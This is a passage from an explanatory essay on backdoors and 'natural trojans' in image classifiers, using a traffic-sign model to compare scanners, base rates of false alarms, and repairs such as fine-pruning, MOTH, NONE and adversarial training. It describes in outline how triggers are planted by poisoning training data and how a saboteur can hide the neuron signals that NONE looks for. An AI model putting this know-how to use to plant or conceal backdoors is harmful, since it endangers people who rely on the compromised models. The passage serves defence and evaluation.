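Adversarial training could also account for some of the gap. When Tao and colleagues searched a strongly defended ResNet-50, they found a patch far over their size limit. But Reese and colleagues point out that the defence used in round 11 is aimed at faint changes to the whole picture, and a patch is a large change to a small area. The defence may therefore have helped less against patches than it would against speckle.

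The choice of pictures could affect the results in either direction. A random victim class may be one of the hard ones, and Tao and colleagues found that patches for a single victim class generally did worse on ImageNet networks than universal ones. Because the two studies differ in all of these ways at once, their results don't show how much each difference contributes. Running the same search on one network with and without the fog could answer part of this question.

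The round 11 results are closer to the traffic-sign buyer's situation, because a real sticker also has to survive weather and stay on the sign. If the scanner tested its sticker only by pasting it onto finished photographs, the sticker's success rate may fall once the engineer simulates those conditions. A trigger that still works close to 100% of the time in rain and fog deserves more suspicion than one that drops to 40%, though a determined attacker can include the same effects when optimising a patch against a clean model.

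### Scanning without clean pictures

Most detectors need at least some clean images. Fu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *FreeEagle* that a defender may have neither clean images nor images with the trigger. Someone who downloads a model from a sharing site can easily be in that position. Data-free detectors try to work from the model alone.

ABS's false alarms jumped when it had only a few pictures, which suggests that a data-free search needs some other way to rule out accidental patterns. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a pre-trained diffusion model, an image generator that refines random noise step by step. The classifier's gradients steer the refinement towards a trigger, and extra noise at each step makes the search less likely to settle on an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The method relies on the recovered patterns transferring more strongly in trojaned networks than in clean ones, so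 a natural trojan that also transfers well would be a hard case for it.

A much larger test of such methods appeared in August 2026. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, a study listed by the German research centre CISPA and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, covers more than 30,000 models and common backdoor attacks. It concludes that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained models, despite strong results reported elsewhere. Improving those methods helped, but serious weaknesses remained. The study also proposes a detector based on convergence speed and reports that it outperforms existing ones.

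"Fail" could mean missed backdoors or false alarms, which would call for opposite corrections. It probably means missed backdoors, because the abstract warns of "a false sense of security", which false alarms would not create, and says that the study analyses how attacks evade detection. The abstract gives no separate rates for the two errors, so it cannot be used to estimate how often these detectors flag clean models. It does suggest that a clean result from a data-free scan of a downloaded model is weak reassurance.

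### When poisoned models are rare

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned. Nobody has measured the proportion among models that people buy or download, but it is presumably far lower. If so, a detector with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the models it flags.

Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and flags 5% of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the result would be:

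| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models are poisoned, or 1.8%. The other 98.2% are false alarms. Catching every poisoned model would barely help, since the share would rise only to 2.0%. In general, if p is the proportion of poisoned models, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

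share of flagged models that are poisoned = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

If p is one half, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the models the same scanner flags would be trojaned. A buyer with a specific reason for suspicion falls in between. If the chance of sabotage was 10% before the scan, a flag raises it to 67%.

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a scanner's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test. A scanner that flagged none of the 108 clean models in round 11 could still have a false-positive rate as high as 2.7%. An evaluator would need to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher than 0.09%.

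The obvious remedy is a second test. In EX-RAY's best TrojAI test, a verdict of "planted" multiplied the odds that a model was poisoned by about 9, which would raise the chance from 1.8% after one scan to about 14%. A second scanner could do better or worse, depending on how often it flags the same clean models as the first. Suppose each scanner flags 5% of clean models, and both flag the same 81% of poisoned ones. If their false alarms are independent, both flag only 0.25% of clean models, and a model flagged twice has about a 24% chance of being poisoned. If both flag 4% of clean models, the chance is 2%, hardly more than after one scan.

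Natural trojans make the second case more likely, because two patch scanners can find the same weakness in the same clean model, as ABS and Neural Cleanse did with the blue octagons. The buyer would learn more from a second test that does not depend on finding a small trigger, such as searching the supplier's training photographs for the sticker.

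## Removing triggers that nobody planted

If the search of the supplier's photographs finds nothing and the sticker appears to be a natural trigger, the traffic-sign model still misreads stop signs. The standard repairs may not help, because they were designed for planted backdoors.

The invented six-neuron model used above to explain EX-RAY shows why natural triggers are hard to remove. In that model, a positive total means "speed limit". Planted sticker B acts through neurons 5 and 6, which are inactive for ordinary signs. Natural sticker A acts through neurons 1 and 2, which the model uses to tell the two signs apart.

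| Neurons removed | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign | Stop sign with planted sticker B | Stop sign with natural sticker A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | +6 | +5 | +4 |
| 5 and 6 | −6 | +6 | −6 | +4 |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 0 | +9 | −2 |

Removing neurons 5 and 6 disables the planted sticker without making the classifier worse. Removing neurons 1 and 2 disables the natural trigger but also stops the classifier from recognising speed-limit signs.

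### Fine-pruning

Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, finds the neurons that respond least, and deletes them. The defender then briefly trains the network on clean pictures to restore any lost accuracy. The method assumes that planted triggers use neurons that ordinary pictures barely activate, as sticker B does.

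Tao and colleagues pruned normally trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2022, keeping the loss of accuracy below two points, then searched each network for triggers again. Patch triggers succeeded as often as before. Style triggers became slightly weaker, with a clear drop on only one network, a VGG19. Two other repair methods, adversarial neuron pruning and neural attention distillation, gave similar results.

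Searching the repaired model for a new trigger is a harder test than retrying the old one, because the repair might block one patch and leave another that works just as well. It is also a fairer test, since an attacker with the repaired model would search again too.

Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the origin of the triggers. Natural trojans use low-level features that the network learned from its normal training data, so further training on clean data does not teach it to ignore them. Removing some natural triggers may do less harm to the classifier, though. In the six-neuron model, sticker C acts through neurons 3 and 4, and both signs would keep their labels without those neurons. Fine-pruning would still leave those neurons in place if ordinary stop signs activate them.

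### Hardening with generated triggers

A network can learn to ignore a trigger if it is trained on images that contain the trigger and have the correct label. For the traffic-sign model, that means pasting the sticker onto images of stop signs, labelling them "stop", and training further. The network may then become sensitive to a slightly different sticker, so the search for triggers and the training have to alternate.

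Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, built a method called MOTH on this idea. They measure how exposed a pair of classes is by the smallest trigger T that turns one into the other:

distance(a → b) = min over T of E[‖T(x) − x‖]

where x is a picture of class a. In a normally trained ImageNet network, the distance from turtle to bird was 615, summed over the three colours, which corresponds to about 205 pixels or a 14 × 14 square. From dog to cat it was 1,058, although most people would find dogs and cats more alike than turtles and birds.

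MOTH starts from a finished network and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a pair of classes.
2. Search for a small trigger in each direction.
3. Stamp the triggers on training pictures of the two classes, keep the correct labels, and update the weights.
4. Record how much the distances grew, and use that to choose the next pair.

The procedure stops when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. Each update has to include both directions, because when the team trained on one direction at a time, the boundary between airplane and deer moved back and forth, shrinking one distance while increasing the other.

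Choosing pairs carefully saves a lot of computation, because a network with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, and some have little room for improvement. The distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 rounds of training, while the distance between deer and horse hardly increased. The scheduler therefore favours pairs that have recently improved, and picks a random pair 30% of the time to catch any it would otherwise miss. Hardening was nine times as fast with the scheduler as without it.

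On normally trained networks, MOTH increased class distances by 119.87% on average and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is an improvement, but attacks are still practical. If the turtle-to-bird trigger grew by the average amount, it would cover about 450 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, the same share as the VGG16 patch. The distance probably increases by more than the average for dissimilar classes like these, and by less for similar ones.

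MOTH worked much better on planted backdoors. Using 5% of the original training data, it lowered their average success rate from almost 100% to 1%, compared with 26.75% for the best of three rival methods.

### How far the protection extends

MOTH generates patch triggers. To test whether training on one kind of trigger also protects against others, Tao and colleagues put their own search tools into MOTH and hardened a CIFAR-10 network in two ways. The table gives the success rates of triggers they searched for after hardening.

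| Trigger | Before hardening | After hardening on patches | After hardening on style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| DFST (style) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| No trigger (clean accuracy) | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |

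Training on patches lowered accuracy by about two points. It greatly weakened patch triggers, including dynamic ones, whose position and content vary from image to image, but weakened style triggers much less. Training on style changes eliminated the filter triggers but left the patch triggers at 82.12%.

Hardening therefore mostly protects against the kind of trigger used in training, but triggers limited by the same distance measure can still differ in kind. Composite triggers have the same pixel-count limit as patches, yet neither form of hardening affected them at all. Tao and colleagues suggest that composite triggers do not depend on the low-level features that hardening removes.

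The table covers one network, and neither version was trained on both kinds of trigger. Training on both might protect against both and lower accuracy by three points, or the two kinds of training might interfere. Even the 26.93% is too high for some uses. If hardening worked as well on the traffic-sign model, a new sticker could still make the model misclassify about one stop sign in four.

### Trojans as flat regions

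MOTH repairs a network after training. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) introduces NONE (short for non-linearity), a method intended to prevent triggers from forming during training.

Their explanation is geometric. Take a picture with three pixels, x, y and z, and a trigger that sets z to 0.6. Stamping it moves the picture (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), and (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Every stamped picture lands on the flat plane z = 0.6. If the trigger always works, the network assigns that whole plane to the target class. In general, the stamped pictures are those that satisfy

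A·x = A·t

where t is the trigger pattern and A is a diagonal matrix holding the mask, with 1 for each stamped pixel and 0 elsewhere. Wang, Zhai and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. Strictly speaking, it is one only if the trigger fixes a single value, because each further value removes another dimension, but the set stays flat.

If a network has only one trigger and that trigger always works, the trigger provably corresponds to exactly one such region. Much of this result follows directly from the stamping formula. Natural trojans do not meet these conditions, because they sometimes fail and a clean network usually has several.

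Measurements inside poisoned networks showed that when a picture carried the trigger, the neurons involved in the backdoor received almost only positive numbers. The usual non-linear function changes only negative numbers, so it has little effect there. This part of the network therefore behaves like a linear model, in which one fixed change can work on every picture.

NONE looks for neurons whose outputs are positive for nearly all training pictures. It removes pictures that produce unusual values in those neurons, resets the neurons to random starting weights, and continues training. The table compares NONE with other training methods. The planted column averages many attacks and datasets, while the natural column averages two CIFAR-10 networks, so the methods are best compared within each column.

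| Training method | Success of planted triggers | Success of natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 79.8% |
| DP-SGD, which limits each picture's influence and adds noise | 30.3% | 75.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | 34.1% | 80.4% |
| Activation clustering | 45.5% | 77.5% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, which targets pictures the network learns unusually fast | 68.6% | 79.3% |
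| NONE | 1.9% | 33–36% |

The last cell gives a range because the paper reports two figures for the same VGG16, 31.49% and 37.49%. The other methods helped against planted triggers but did almost nothing against natural ones. NONE did better on both, but the natural triggers that remained still worked about a third of the time.

It did less well on networks trained on TrojAI's traffic signs. The success rate of natural triggers fell only from 72.09% to 56.68% on a VGG11, and from 54.33% to 34.98% on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy dropped by an average of 3.9 points across the four networks, and by about nine points on the CIFAR-10 VGG16. The success rates are averages over triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image, so they are not directly comparable with the patch results for MOTH.

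NONE also has trouble with large planted triggers. On CIFAR-10, a trigger covering 22% of the picture still worked 32.27% of the time, and one covering 39% worked almost always. A saboteur who controls the original training can also hide the telltale neuron values. When Wang, Zhai and colleagues trained such a network and applied NONE, the planted trigger still worked 68% to 95% of the time, depending on how strongly the neuron values had been hidden.

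### Ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training is older and more common than either method. It teaches a network to keep the correct label when a picture changes by up to a set amount. This protects against the faint, image-specific changes that MOTH does not address, but a patch can easily exceed the set amount.

Tao and colleagues tested networks that had been trained against changes measured by their length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A patch that changes every colour value it covers by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length of 0.5 × √(3k), where k is the number of pixels. For a patch of 484 pixels, the size of the VGG16 one, that is about 19. The strongest of the five networks had been trained against lengths up to 5, which such a patch reaches at 33 pixels, or roughly 6 × 6.

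Adversarial training still helped somewhat beyond that range. In the MOTH study, an adversarially trained ImageNet network had a dog-to-cat distance of 1,598, about 50% larger than the ordinary network's 1,058. Its triggers also began to look like parts of the target class, such as a cat's face or a bird's beak. But Tao and colleagues' strongest network, the one that needed an oversized patch, classified only 56.13% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary one.

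With weaker adversarial training, patches within the size limit still worked over 70% of the time. Results for style triggers were erratic, with a success rate of 20% on the network trained at strength 1 and 60% on the one trained at strength 3.

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to plant. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) poisoned 5% of the training examples by pasting a small sticker onto correctly labelled pictures of the target class. They compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same data.

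| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training pushes the network towards features that survive small changes. A solid sticker is such a feature, and in the poisoned pictures it always appears with the target class. The network therefore relies on the sticker more than an ordinary network would, since an ordinary network can also use many faint textures.

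That explanation applies best to attacks with correct labels. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred this narrower claim to a general trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) described the trade-off as a general observation across five studies, but said only that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

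Adversarially trained networks' preference for robust features can also help with removing triggers. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover triggers and then trained the networks to ignore them. Afterward, a complicated watermark trigger still worked 39.8% of the time on an ordinary ImageNet network and 4.0% of the time on an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network had learned the trigger from mislabeled images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labeled images, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

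### Choosing between rejecting, repairing, restricting and retraining

If the evidence suggests that somebody planted the sticker and the supplier cannot explain it, the organisation should usually reject the model. MOTH might well remove that sticker's effect, but whoever planted it could have added another trigger of a kind that the repair does not cover. The organisation should keep an untouched copy of the model before attempting any repair, because hardening can erase the differences that tests of origin rely on.

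A natural sticker is a weaker reason to reject a model, because Tao and colleagues found natural trojans in every model they searched, and a replacement will probably have some too. Switching makes sense if the same search, with the same size limit and number of restarts, finds only larger or less reliable triggers in the new model. A supplier could help by hardening its models and publishing their class distances, as Tao, Liu and colleagues propose. A later poisoning attempt would then show up as an unexpectedly short distance between classes.

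Repair is a good option for an organisation that has the model's weights, some representative photographs and a clear idea of which attacks it fears. For a road-sign classifier, the organisation would harden the model against stickers under simulated rain and fog, starting with pairs of signs that are dangerous to confuse, such as stop and speed limit. It should then search for triggers again, including kinds left out of the hardening, and check accuracy for each class. These repair results date from 2020 to 2022, so newer types of network need to be tested separately.

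Retraining makes most sense when the training data explain the trigger. If nearly all the speed-limit photographs show the same roadside reflector, retraining with new photographs that lack it addresses the cause. Repeating the training on the original photographs would probably bring the weakness back, since Tao and colleagues' natural triggers still worked at least about half the time on networks retrained this way. If a skilled saboteur may have edited the weights, training a new network from scratch with trusted code and data is safer than repairing the old one. Adding adversarial training is risky if the organisation cannot vouch for the photographs.

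Some organisations can do none of this because they have only a finished model that they cannot change, but they can still restrict its use. An attacker has few chances to show a sticker to a classifier that sorts pictures from a locked warehouse, whereas anyone can put one on a road sign. A vehicle could compare the classifier's output with a map of known signs and slow down when the two differ.

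Filters on incoming pictures are a poor substitute for such limits. Besides STRIP, Tao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of a picture with black masks and checks whether the label changes. For natural triggers, it could guarantee the correct label on almost no pictures. They attribute this to the large area these triggers cover, since a mask big enough to hide one also hides the parts of the picture needed to classify it.
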